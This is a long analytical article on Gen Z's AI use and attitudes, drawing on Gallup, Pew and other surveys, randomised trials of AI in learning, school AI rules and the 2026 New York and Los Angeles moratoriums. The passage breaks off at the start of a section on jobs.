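Adults' use of AI outside work rose by ten points in the same year that Gen Z's weekly use rose by four. If Gen Z's use had also risen by ten points, Gallup would almost certainly have detected it. Gallup is therefore probably right that young people's use grew more slowly than other people's, though the two figures it chose are poor evidence for this.

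The comparison is still imperfect because asking whether people used AI last week can produce different answers from asking how often they usually use it, and the two surveys recruit people differently. Bick, Blandin and Deming's sample of adults also includes people in their twenties. If use grew slowly in that group, it must have risen by more than ten points among older people.

Adults' use was still growing after Gallup finished its survey. By the second quarter of 2026, the share of adults using AI weekly outside work was three points below Gallup's late-winter figure for Gen Z. Equitable Growth put the share using it for any purpose at 62% in May 2026, up from 45% in August 2024. In the same month, a poll by the research firm SSRS, *AI Usage in America* (2026), found that 65% of adults had used an AI platform in the past week.

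Comparing changes within one of these surveys is safer than comparing levels between them. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) reported on a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, in which 28% used AI at work daily or weekly. Bick, Blandin and Deming's figure for weekly use at work was 11 percentage points higher a few months later. Growth in use is unlikely to explain all of that difference.

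### Pew's figures for adults under 30

Pew's figures at first appear to contradict Gallup's. In *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots such as ChatGPT in February 2026, up from 55% in 2024.

| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Use them daily, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% |
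| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% |

The margin of error for the youngest group was 4.3 points in 2026. If it was similar in 2024, a change of about six points would be statistically significant, and the 11-point rise is well above that. Pew also changed its question. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up should have said yes to the first question but could well say no to the second, so the real growth may have been larger.

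But Pew's comparison covers a longer period than Gallup's. It starts in August 2024, seven months before Gallup's first survey, and much of the growth could have happened in those months. Pew also has separate figures for ChatGPT, including a measurement from 2025. In the year to February 2026, ChatGPT use rose in every age group except the under-30s, of whom 61% used it. This fits Gallup's finding of little growth among young people over the same year.

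Together, the two sets of figures suggest that young adults' use grew quickly until early 2025 and more slowly afterwards, a slowdown that Gallup's surveys alone cannot show. But some of the growth may have gone to ChatGPT's competitors, since 30% of adults under 30 also use Google's Gemini.

The lead that adults under 30 have over those aged 30 to 49 in chatbot use has also shrunk, from 14 percentage points in 2024 to five in 2026. By then, the older group was at least as likely to use chatbots every day.

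Pew found more daily users than Gallup (31% compared with 22%) but fewer users overall (66% compared with 81%). The difference in daily use is too large to be sampling error alone. Gallup's phrase "in your daily life" may have led some respondents to leave out their use at work. Pew also split frequent use into finer categories, such as "several times a day" and "almost constantly", which may have made "about once a day" seem a moderate answer. Gallup's definition of generative AI covers more than chatbots, so it would include more occasional users in the overall figure. Gallup's sample, unlike Pew's, also included 14- to 17-year-olds. Neither daily figure is an exact measure of the share of young people who use AI every day.

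### Why use held steady while enthusiasm fell

Hrynowski told Axios that the steady level of use reflects "reticent acceptance that this technology is here to stay". In support of this, 52% of K-12 students expect to need AI skills for their education after high school, and 48% for their careers. Students who expect to need these skills have a reason to practise them even if they don't enjoy it. But Gallup has not shown that these students are the ones using AI now.

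A second possibility is that schools and employers make young people use AI. Workplaces seem to matter. In 2025, among Gen Z workers whose employers did not ban AI, 55% of those with extremely clear rules used it weekly for work, compared with 13% of those whose employers had no policy. However, employers are more likely to write rules where AI suits the job, and employers that allow AI don't necessarily require it. Work could also explain only part of young people's AI use. In 2025, only half as many Gen Z adults used AI monthly for work as in daily life, so about half of the regular users must have had some other reason.

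Many of those reasons are personal. Gottfried and colleagues found that a third of adults under 30 used chatbots for fun, 30% for information on diet and fitness, 27% for medical advice and 20% for emotional support or advice. Bosses and teachers rarely require any of these uses. Compulsory schoolwork may explain some of students' AI use, even if AI itself is optional, but compulsion is a weak explanation for Gen Z's use as a whole.

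Use may instead have stopped growing because most of the young people willing to try AI had already done so. Gottfried and colleagues asked adults who did not use chatbots how likely they were to start in the coming year. About seven in ten said it was unlikely, 16% somewhat likely and 5% highly likely. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using them. If Gen Z's non-users were equally reluctant, and everyone who called it at least somewhat likely did start, the share of Gen Z using AI would rise by only about four points. Most of the non-users in this Pew survey are over 50, though, and younger ones may be easier or harder to persuade.

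This explains why the share of young people who use AI at all stayed flat (79% and then 81%) better than it explains weekly use. Nearly a third of Gen Z uses AI, but less than once a week. These people were willing to try it, and weekly use would rise quickly if they used it more often. They may not have found enough uses for it.

People can also use AI without being enthusiastic about it, because companies have built it into products they already had. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 72% of adults under 30 read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Gallup defined generative AI as something that responds to instructions, but a respondent might reasonably count a search that produced such a summary as AI use.

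The simplest explanation is that people use tools they find useful, whether or not they like them. This fits Pew's finding that three in ten American adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it, with little difference by age. Since about half of adults use chatbots, roughly six in ten users found them helpful for productivity. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 56% of Gen Z agreed that AI could help people work faster, but only 22% felt excited about it.

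Agreement that AI speeds up work had fallen by ten points since 2025, which seems to count against the explanation that young people kept using AI because it was useful. But even after the fall, more of them believed that AI saves time than used it weekly. The drop could have come largely from people who rarely or never used AI, whose change of mind would have had little effect on weekly use.

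## Fears about learning and thinking, and what studies of learners find

Gen Z became less convinced between the two surveys that AI is useful. In both years, Gallup asked whether AI tools could help with working and learning faster, and whether AI would help or hurt respondents' own ability to search for accurate information, come up with new ideas, and think carefully about information (which Gallup calls critical thinking).

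| Belief | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools can help with working faster | 66% | 56% | −10 |
| AI tools can help with learning faster | 53% | 46% | −7 |
| AI will help my search for accurate information | 43% | 37% | −6 |
| AI will hurt it | 38% | 39% | +1 |
| AI will help me come up with new ideas | 42% | 31% | −11 |
| AI will hurt this | 36% | 38% | +2 |
| AI will help me think carefully | 22% | 25% | +3 |
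| AI will hurt this | 49% | 42% | −7 |

Changes of more than about four points are statistically significant in the full sample. By that standard, the share of respondents expecting a benefit fell for four of the five benefits and hardly changed for the fifth, help with careful thinking. The share expecting a harm fell for one of the three harms and did not rise for the other two.

Many of those who stopped expecting AI to help seem to have become neutral. The share who thought AI would help their ability to come up with new ideas fell 11 points, while the share who thought it would neither help nor hurt rose from about 22% to 31%. For finding accurate information, the neutral share rose from about 19% to 24%.

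This fits the fall in excitement better than the rise in anger. People who no longer expect AI to give them ideas have less to be excited about. But their fear that AI will harm their thinking did not grow on any of these three measures, so it can't explain why more of them were angry. It may still explain some of the anger Gallup found in both years.

### The fall in worry about critical thinking

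Gallup wrote in its 2026 report that concerns about critical thinking were "not significantly different" from the year before, but the share expecting harm fell from 49% to 42%, which seems to be a significant change. Sampling error alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 700 pairs of surveys, and rounding doesn't explain the discrepancy because the unrounded fall must have been at least six points.

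The likeliest explanation seems to be that Gallup compared the shares who expected AI to help, which rose from 22% to 25%, too little to be significant. Gallup's article on the survey also used only the "help" shares to describe changes in the other two abilities. Alternatively, Gallup may have tested only the strongest answer, "hurt a lot", which could have held steady while "hurt a little" became less common, or it may have made a mistake. In any case, a reader of the report would not learn that this worry had eased.

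Gallup's commentary gives the opposite impression. Its article says that Gen Z is "more widely questioning" AI's effects on cognitive skills, particularly in areas tied to thinking, learning and creativity. Stephanie Marken, a senior partner at Gallup, described the generation as "increasingly concerned about its long-term impact on learning, trust and career readiness", in a statement quoted by the news site Higher Ed Dive. The figures show less faith that AI speeds up learning, which is not the same as more concern that it does harm. More respondents still expect AI to hurt careful thinking than any other ability, and careful thinking also has the widest gap between those who expect harm and those who expect help.

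Respondents also distinguish between getting a task done and becoming better at it. In 2025, 72% agreed that AI could help them find information more easily, but only 43% thought it would help their ability to search for accurate information. Even among daily users that year, more expected AI to hurt their thinking (43%) than to help it (33%), although most thought AI helped them find information and come up with ideas. Gallup suggested that daily users "arguably have the most reliable understanding" of how AI affects their abilities, but in experiments, students often misjudge how much they have learned with AI.

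### The question behind the 80% figure

The most quoted result on learning is that eight in ten young people think AI will probably make it harder. Gallup asked how likely it was that "AI designed to mainly complete tasks faster" would "make learning more difficult in the future"; 34% answered "very likely" and 46% "somewhat likely".

The text of Gallup's report paraphrases this as a belief that "using AI tools will make it more difficult for them to learn", which changes the meaning in two ways. The question was about AI built mainly for speed, which might make respondents think of a program that writes an essay on request but not one that explains algebra. It also asked about learning in general, so respondents could have been thinking of younger children or of classmates who cheat. The Walton Family Foundation's wording, "relying on AI to complete tasks faster", is closer to the question,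 though the question didn't mention relying on AI.

The answers to Gallup's other questions show how much this matters. Only 42% of respondents expected AI to hurt their own careful thinking. And 46% agreed that AI tools could help with learning faster, so at least a quarter of respondents must have agreed with that and also said that speed-focused AI would probably make learning harder. Those answers don't necessarily conflict, because a student can believe that they learn faster when a chatbot explains something well but learn nothing when it does their homework.

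The answer options may also have raised the figure. Respondents could choose between two degrees of "likely" and two of "not likely", with no neutral option. About a third of respondents chose the neutral option on the question about careful thinking, so some of the 46% who said "somewhat likely" here may have held no firm view. The 80% is not evidence that fear is growing, because Gallup published no 2025 figure to compare it with.

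The claim that young people think AI is making them stupid goes further still. Stewart and Tanner cite a workplace survey in which 46% of Gen Z workers said AI was making them "dumber", compared with 39% of workers overall. Gallup did not ask respondents whether AI had already had this effect on them.

Gen Z adults were more pessimistic than K-12 students. Higher Ed Dive reported that 83% of the adults and 74% of the students thought speed-focused AI was likely to make learning harder, a gap larger than sampling error would explain. Route Fifty reported that men and Black respondents were also less worried than their peers. Students, men and Black respondents all use AI more than average, which fits the link Gallup found between using AI and feeling better about it. Adults may also be comparing their own education with what they see now, since most of them finished school before chatbots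 were common.

Other polls have found similar levels of worry about young people as a group. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a telephone poll conducted that April, found that 83% of Gen Z adults were concerned that AI would diminish the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves. The share who were very concerned was 44% among Gen Z adults and 54% among all adults. A month earlier, only 49% of Gallup's respondents had expected AI to hurt their own careful thinking.

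Polls about creativity show the same gap. Pew Research Center (2025) found that far more Americans expected AI to erode people's creative thinking than to improve it, and Stewart and Tanner report that 61% of adults under 30 expected it to get worse. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 38% expected AI to hurt their own ability to come up with ideas. The polls differ in wording and age range, but young people may worry more about AI's effects on others than on themselves.

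Most young adults also think college students are more likely to use AI to avoid learning than to help them learn. In Quinnipiac University's *Americans Want College Students Taught AI but Wary of AI Use* (2026), 58% of 18- to 34-year-olds held this view, while 35% thought students were more likely to use AI to learn. Among people aged 50 to 64, 43% said avoid and 52% said learn. Younger adults have seen more of how students use AI, which gives their view some weight, but cheating is also easier to notice and remember than a classmate using a chatbot to understand a lecture.

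### What counts as evidence about learning

Opinion polls cannot settle whether AI makes learning harder. The strongest evidence comes from randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign students by chance to work with or without AI. The groups should then be alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the AI. Students have to take the final test without AI, because a test taken with it measures what the student and the chatbot can do together, which may be very different from what the student has learned.

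Few studies of AI in education give strong evidence of cause and effect. In a review for Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) found 52, drawing on a repository that had grown to 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026. An earlier edition, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), had found 20. None of those 20 tested AI with students in American schools, but five of the studies added since then did.

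For the update, Walker and colleagues used an AI model to screen most of the candidate papers, and at least two researchers checked each included study. Most papers in the repository have not yet been peer reviewed. The Walton Family Foundation, which also sponsors Gallup's survey, and Google.org helped pay for the work. The reviewers' conclusions are mixed throughout, with little sign that this funding made them generous towards AI.

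Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, covered the review for Education Week and noted that even the more promising uses came with caveats. Recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have reported more positive results for AI in education. Pooling makes an estimate more precise, but no more trustworthy if the studies are weak, and Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, reported on a new review that found these meta-analyses deeply flawed.

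Walker and colleagues distinguish between students using AI to produce work, such as a drafted essay or a solved problem, and using it to support their learning, such as by asking for an explanation or feedback on their own attempt. They conclude that the second use appears better for learning, though neither improves it consistently.

### When AI does the work

In the best-known trial, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye four 90-minute mathematics practice sessions over a semester. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and another with a version that drew on guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had no AI.

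Students with the ordinary chatbot did better during practice, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm, probably because students still had to solve the problems, while those with the ordinary chatbot could ask for solutions and so practised less. Students were randomly assigned a version, which makes this trial unusually good evidence that the way a chatbot responds affects learning.

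An MIT Media Lab study attracted more attention in 2025 but is much weaker evidence. Kosmyna and colleagues asked about 55 students and university staff to write essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. In the ChatGPT group, 83% could not quote from their own essay, compared with 11% of the others. The researchers also recorded brain activity, and Stewart and Tanner report that they found weaker connectivity in the ChatGPT group.

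Each of the three groups had about 18 people, so 83% is only about 15 participants. The memory result is also unsurprising, since people who let a chatbot write their sentences have less to remember. Lower brain connectivity during a task suggests that the writers were putting in less effort at the time, but it doesn't show that their brains had changed or that they would think less well the next day. The experiment supports only the narrow conclusion that people remember little of an essay they didn't really write.

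Barcaui (2025) tested memory over a longer period, in a randomised trial of 85 business students in Brazil. The students prepared a presentation about AI using either ChatGPT or traditional study materials. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had used traditional materials understood the subject better. They had also spent longer on it (5.8 hours compared with 3.2), so ChatGPT may have reduced learning mainly by letting students stop sooner. Teachers would still have reason to worry, because saving time is one of the main reasons students use it.

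These trials put students in situations designed by researchers, but Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in ordinary use. They analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online mathematics program used in American schools and colleges. Some of its problems are plain text, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, while others depend on graphs, which were harder to enter. If students were using AI to skip practice, their habits should have changed more on the text problems than on the graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

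The researchers found that older students began to spend less time on text problems, relative to graph problems, when nobody was supervising them. On later supervised questions, their odds of answering text problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. If students had been getting 80% right (odds of four to one), a 25% fall in the odds would bring them to 75% (three to one).

Because nobody assigned students to use ChatGPT, something else, such as a decline in reading skills, could have made text problems harder for them. But weaker readers would probably have needed more time on text problems, and these students spent less. The study is the best evidence that some American students have learned less because of AI, although the researchers inferred the AI use from the pattern rather than observing it.

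### When AI explains, questions or gives feedback

Results are better but less consistent when AI supports students' own work. The table gives Walker and colleagues' summary of the main results of six randomised trials with school students.

| Students | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US, 6,997 in grades 6–8 | Maths practice software with and without an AI tutor | No overall gain on a later test |
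| Sierra Leone, 1,423 in grades 7–8 | Maths teaching with an AI tutor in half of lessons, and standard teaching | AI group ahead by 0.26 standard deviations |
| England, 344 aged 14–15 | Studying texts with a chatbot, with notes, or with both | Notes, with or without the chatbot, beat the chatbot alone |
| Belgium and Spain, 122 in high school | A chatbot that reasoned step by step, and one that gave only the solution | Step-by-step group performed better |
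| Taiwan, 90 in grade 10 | Science inquiry with AI questioning, with feedback from classmates, or with neither | AI group better at argument and critical thinking |
| US, 58 in high school | An interactive AI textbook and an ordinary digital one | AI group ahead at once and 3–7 days later |

The first trial in the table, by Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026), is by far the largest, covering 20 American schools. Students who had the AI tutor worked more slowly and finished fewer questions. Any benefit from its hints and explanations was too small to produce an overall gain. The tutor helped on only one practised item, and only when the software required three correct answers in a row before students could move on. Perhaps students who had to prove they understood had more reason to read the explanations.

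After eight weeks, the gain in Sierra Leone was enough to move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Students who were already strong at mathematics gained most. Google, which makes the tutor, ran the trial with a partner organisation. Teachers set the objectives, students worked in pairs and the class discussed the results, so some of the gain may have come from well-organised lessons rather than the AI.

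The difference between these two trials may also be partly due to what the AI replaced. Students without the AI tutor already had practice software in the American trial, but had standard lessons in the Sierra Leonean one. An AI tutor has less to add where students already have good materials and quick feedback.

College students have also learned from ordinary chatbots. Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked 211 American undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical subject and write an essay on it, with or without generative AI. Those with AI knew more about the subject immediately afterwards and a week later. Among the AI users, those who mainly asked for explanations kept more of their gains than those who mainly asked the AI to draft the essay.

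That last comparison is only a correlation, because the experiment randomly assigned who could use AI but let students choose how to use it. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or diligent to begin with, and might have remembered more anyway. Much of the argument that getting explanations from AI helps learning and getting finished work harms it rests on comparisons like this one, or between studies of different students in different subjects. The trials in Türkiye and in Belgium and Spain are more convincing on this point because researchers randomly assigned the kind of help each student received.

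Giving students the answer can still help them learn. Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students AI feedback on a set of tasks. Those who immediately received the correct answer with an explanation learned more than those who first received encouragement and hints. The students had all submitted work before the AI commented on it, so their situation differed from that of students who ask for an answer to avoid trying.

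Only a few trials have directly measured critical thinking, the ability Gallup's respondents worry about most, and their results are mixed. The tenth-graders in Taiwan improved their critical thinking when a chatbot asked them for reasons. But Stadler and colleagues (2024) had 91 German university students research a scientific topic for 20 minutes, and found that those using ChatGPT, which supplied reasons for them, argued less well than those using Google search, though they spent less mental effort.

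Teachers' use of AI can also affect how much students learn. Langreo (2026) reported in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* that having a human tutor involved is a key factor in how well AI-assisted tutoring works. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that gave 900 American tutors suggestions during a session for what to say next. The tutors' students mastered more of the material, and the students of weaker and less experienced tutors gained most.

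A trial in Turkey by Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave 193 teachers access to a general chatbot. Their students' average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among students of the lower-performing teachers. Students also became less motivated and less confident, even though nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI. Most teachers used the chatbot to produce teaching materials and changed little of what it gave them. They may have skipped the useful part of preparing a lesson, much as students do with homework.

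### What correlations add

Researchers call handing mental work to a tool "cognitive offloading". According to Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026), this can free students to explore ideas, but it can also let them skip the effort they would have learned from. Several widely cited studies of offloading are surveys, which can link AI use to weaker thinking but cannot easily show which leads to the other.

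Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, about 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. According to Stewart and Tanner, workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. Their effort also shifted from analysis towards checking the AI's output and overseeing the task.

Trust in AI may have made these workers careless, or they may have trusted it most on routine tasks, such as tidying up an email, that need little critical thought. The survey measured how people approached particular tasks, not whether their ability to think had declined, so it is better evidence about how AI changes office work than about whether AI harms the mind. It also wasn't a study of young people or students.

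Gerlich (2025) found that people who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking and offloaded more of their thinking, especially among younger participants. This is closer to what Gallup's respondents fear, but the cause could run in either direction, because people who dislike effortful thinking have more reason to hand it to a chatbot. Age could also explain part of the correlation, since younger people use AI more and may differ from older people in education and experience. Studies like this would be weak evidence alone, but the trials in Türkiye and Brazil, which randomly assigned who used AI, make it more plausible that some of the correlation reflects real harm.

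### How well the fears match the evidence

Taken literally, Gallup's question is about AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster", the kind of use with the strongest evidence of harm. Some good experiments support the 80% who thought such AI would probably make learning harder. Gallup's paraphrase covers AI tools in general, and that broader claim has much less support, because students in several trials learned more with AI than without it.

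How much harm AI is doing to Gen Z depends on how they use it, which Gallup's question about frequency does not measure. *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) reported that AI's effects can also differ with a child's age and the skills the child is developing. Most of the new trials took place in colleges, so their results may not apply to younger students, who may still be learning to read the kind of article a 20-year-old would ask a chatbot to summarise.

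Students' impressions are not a reliable guide to these effects. In the English trial, students preferred the chatbot to taking notes and thought it more helpful, although those who used only the chatbot learned least. Walker and colleagues found the same in several other studies, where students enjoyed AI more or found the work easier without learning more. Changes in enthusiasm, such as the fall Gallup recorded, therefore don't show whether AI is helping or harming learning.

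The trials cannot test the larger fear that a generation will lose the ability to think for itself. Researchers usually measured learning on the same day or within about a week, and even Barcaui's 45 days is short compared with an education. Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains from AI last over the long term, and it is just as uncertain whether losses do. No school could reasonably assign children at random to years with or without AI. Rismanchian and colleagues' method is a more practical way to look for lasting harm, since researchers could repeat the comparison each year as students who have always had chatbots move through school. The method will become harder to use, though, as AI gets better at reading graphs.

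## What students report about AI at school

Schools influence how students use AI through their rules and the tools they allow or buy. In both surveys, Gallup asked K-12 students what their schools were doing about AI and how ready they expected to be for it after high school.

| What K-12 students said | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My school has AI rules | 51% | 74% | +23 | 6.3 |
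| I can reach AI tools from school computers | 36% | 49% | +13 | 6.3 |
| I may use AI for schoolwork (if school has rules) | 55% | 65% | +10 | about 8 |
| My school provides AI tools | not asked | 28% | – | – |
| I will know how to use AI after high school | 44% | 56% | +12 | 6.3 |
| I will need AI skills for further study | 47% | 52% | +5 | 6.3 |
| I will need AI skills for my career | 45% | 48% | +3 | 6.3 |
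| Most or all classmates use AI when they shouldn't | 32% | 41% | +9 | 6.3 |

### Rules and access

Among students whose schools have AI rules, 65% may use AI for schoolwork. Walsh and Hrynowski both left out that condition in the same article. Since 74% of K-12 students attend schools with AI rules, about 48% of all K-12 students may use AI under those rules, up from 28% in 2025. The share whose schools had rules but who could not use AI, or were unsure, grew only from about 23% to 26%, so most of the growth was in rules that allow AI.

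Gallup's "allow" figure includes students who said permission depended on the assignment or the teacher. Classrooms in the same school can differ widely. Michael Martin, a high school principal in Ohio, told Education Week (2026) that without a policy, teachers will use AI "in different ways" and with different levels of understanding.

These figures are students' perceptions, and Gallup did not check them against schools' written policies. In 2026, 19% of students were unsure whether their school had a policy, according to the Walton Family Foundation, which leaves about 7% who said it had none. Some of the 23-point rise may come from students learning about rules that already existed, in which case fewer schools wrote new rules than the rise suggests.

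The students surveyed in 2026 were also older, and few were still in middle school. In 2025, 54% of high school students reported AI rules, compared with 45% of middle school students. The rise from the high school figure is still about 20 points.

Far more students could access AI from a school computer (49%) than said their school provided it (28%). The others may have been able to open a free chatbot that the school had not blocked. Hrynowski suggested to Walsh that schools unable to afford licences for everyone are letting students use free versions or a family subscription.

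Gallup's findings on household income only partly fit that explanation. In 2026, students from lower-income households were the most likely to say they could use AI for schoolwork, but also the most likely to say their school provided the tools. They were the least likely to report having rules, while middle-income students were the least likely to have access to AI on school computers. If the three income groups were equal in size, a difference between two of them would need to be about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

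The pattern was different in 2025, when Gallup compared counties. In the richest counties, 66% of students reported AI rules, 39% could use AI for schoolwork and 26% faced a ban. In the poorest, 34% reported rules, 15% could use AI for schoolwork and 19% faced a ban. Poorer schools may have caught up since, but the two sets of figures don't show that they did, because a county's median income is a poor guide to any one family's.

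### Readiness and need

The share of students who expect to know how to use AI in daily life rose 12 points, well beyond sampling error. But the question measures confidence, and Gallup did not test students' skills. Students in the 2026 survey were also closer to graduation on average, which may have made some of them more confident.

The share of students who expect to need these skills shows no such clear change. For further study, it rose five points from 47% in 2025, which is within sampling error. Gallup's summary calls this "an increased majority", but 47% was not a majority. Gallup was more cautious about the three-point rise for careers, calling the result similar to the year before.

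In 2025, slightly more students expected to need AI skills for further study than expected to know how to use AI. By 2026, more expected to know how to use AI than expected to need it. This weakens the sponsors' portrayal of schools as leaving Gen Z unprepared, although 44% of students still did not agree that they would be ready.

Students seem to want AI in school. In 2025, 47% agreed that schools should let them use it for classwork and homework, and 52% agreed that schools should be required to teach them how. The Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Sees AI as Part of Their Future* (2026) reports that 78% of students think AI should have a place in the classroom. Support probably did not grow by 31 points in a year, because the 2025 question let students answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed. The foundation contrasts the 78% with the 22% who wanted AI "completely prohibited", so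 the 78% would include even a student who would allow AI for just one assignment a term.

### Classmates and parents

Gallup asked students how many of their classmates used AI for schoolwork when they weren't supposed to. Hrynowski told Walsh that Gallup asked indirectly because students might not admit to breaking rules themselves. But the answers reflect suspicion as much as cheating, since one student who boasts about a chatbot essay may lead 29 classmates to revise their guesses.

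The rise from 32% to 41% is also weaker than it looks. Among high school students alone, the 2025 figure was 35%, and the six-point rise from there is about as large as sampling error could produce. The spread of rules may have contributed too, because with more rules in place, more of the same behaviour would count as using AI "when they aren't supposed to".

In its 2025 report, Gallup argued that unclear rules were probably contributing to misuse. A year later, more schools had rules and perceived misuse had not fallen, but Gallup did not publish a new figure for how clear the rules were. In 2025, only 36% of students with rules called them "extremely clear", and 47% of all students had at some point wanted to use AI for schoolwork without knowing if they could. The Walton Family Foundation reported that these students had "avoided using AI", but the question did not cover what they did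 next.

In 2026, 59% of students had also talked about AI with their parents. Of those, 83% had discussed how AI might affect the world and 79% the risk of relying on it too much. About six in ten had talked about using it to learn, using it to work more efficiently, or their school's rules.

Rules at home were the least common topic of these conversations, at 51%, or about 30% of all students, although Gallup describes the conversations in its heading as "particularly on its risks and rules". The true share may be lower, because Gallup reached these teenagers through parents who had agreed to pass on a survey, and such parents may talk with their children more than most.

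### Whether guidance builds confidence

The sponsors base their case for clear rules largely on a 2025 comparison. At schools that allowed AI, 57% of students expected to know how to use it after graduation, compared with 32% at schools that did not. That gap of 25 percentage points means the first group was nearly 80% more likely to expect this, not "25% more likely", as the Walton Family Foundation's press release said.

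The press release credited "clear guidance" for the difference, but confidence was linked to permission to use AI. A ban can also be clear, yet students whose schools banned AI were the least confident, below even those at schools with no clear policy, whose figure must have been about 42% to produce the overall 44%.

Permission may have helped by giving students practice. It could also have been a sign of other advantages. Schools in rich counties were more likely to grant it, and students there may have had more help with technology at home.

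Even if permission caused the whole difference in confidence, the spread of rules would explain only a small part of the increase since 2025. In 2026, about 48% of students had permission, up to 26% had rules but no permission, and 26% reported no rules. If each group had kept its 2025 level of confidence, overall confidence would have risen three points, to about 47%. It actually rose 12 points. Gallup wrote that growing confidence "may be due, in part, to changes happening at schools", but students may have become more confident mainly through another year of using AI, much of it outside school.

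Gen Z's feelings about AI worsened while school rules on AI spread, which suggests that rules and access alone won't win young people over. Gallup similarly describes a "credibility challenge that access alone will not solve".

Gen Z's worsening feelings about AI do not show that school guidance fails. Most of Gen Z has left school, and Gallup has not published students' feelings separately for 2026. The 2025 anxiety figures imply that students count for about three-eighths of the total. If students' excitement had not fallen, Gen Z adults' excitement would have had to fall by about 22 points, so students' excitement probably fell too. It might have fallen further without the new rules. A student can also be confident with a chatbot and still resent its effect on the job market or on classmates' honesty.

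The larger gap in the evidence is that Gallup's 2026 survey asked about rules, permission and tools, none of which measures whether students are taught to use AI well. A school can forbid AI-written essays without ever teaching its students how to use AI. Gallup recommended structured use that builds skill, but its survey neither supports nor refutes that advice. Trials in which AI helped more when it explained than when it did the work are stronger support, although the benefits were inconsistent.

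### New York and Los Angeles

The country's two largest school districts moved the other way on September 2, 2026. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students up to 8th grade, nearly 600,000 children. It has exceptions for students with disabilities, English learners and career programmes such as computer science. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

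Los Angeles went further and barred students of all ages from using AI, but only on district-owned devices. Before that, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after lessons in digital citizenship, a district spokesperson told the education news site K-12 Dive. That was close to what Gallup's sponsors recommend, and the district did not say the arrangement had failed. Blume (2026) reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that senior administrators imposed the moratorium on their own authority, in the spirit of an earlier school board vote to limit screen time. Board member Kelly Gonez had thought the previous year's policy still applied, so students answering Gallup may also be wrong about their schools' rules.

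New York's policy for high schools is closer to the sponsors' advice than the word "moratorium" suggests. Up to 50,000 students will try selected AI tools under a trained teacher's supervision. One of the tools, Edia, coaches students in mathematics for at most 20 minutes a week and asks them to explain their reasoning. All high school students will also have two 45-minute classes a year on what AI is and what its risks are. The city and the sponsors disagree mainly about younger children and how much AI use is enough.

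Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, objected that children from better-off families would learn to use AI anyway while "the poor kids in New York City" would suffer. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026) also quoted Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group and had the opposite complaint, that the pilots would make high school students "guinea pigs for big tech".

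Gallup found that lower-income students are the most likely to get AI tools from their schools. This partly supports Brizard's objection, since those students have more to lose from a ban. But free chatbots are available on any phone, and missing a year of AI at age ten is unlikely to matter much because the tools will have changed by the time the child looks for work. The objection is stronger in Los Angeles, where the moratorium includes students about to graduate.

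Both districts will find it hard to keep AI out. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Stanford education professor Victor Lee says generative AI is now part of so many products that it is "hard to disentangle". Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries above Google's search results, but students will still see them. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reports that Google has since announced that schools must opt in to AI to keep using its search engine, and that Los Angeles was reviewing the plan in November. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor, thinks districts can still turn off the most problematic features and hopes the moratoriums will give schools time to work out what a safe product would look like.

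Gallup's next survey will show little about the effects. Nearly all the New York children under the moratorium were born after 2012 and are too young to count as Gen Z, and a national sample of about 650 students would include perhaps a dozen from New York and fewer from Los Angeles. New York has set up a coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts to assess the policy during the year. This will be difficult because the moratorium began in every elementary and middle school at once, so the city's schools have no similar children for comparison. The high school pilots would be easier to assess because at most five classes take part in each school. The city could choose those classes by lottery and compare their results with those of the classes not chosen.

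## Fears about jobs, and what employment data show

Gen Z workers became more wary of AI in the same year that students grew more confident about using it. In both surveys, Gallup asked workers to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. It also asked whether they would trust work more if it was done by AI alone, by a person with AI's help, or without AI.

| What Gen Z workers said | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points | Change needed |
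|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks outweigh benefits | 37% | 48% | +11 | about 7 |
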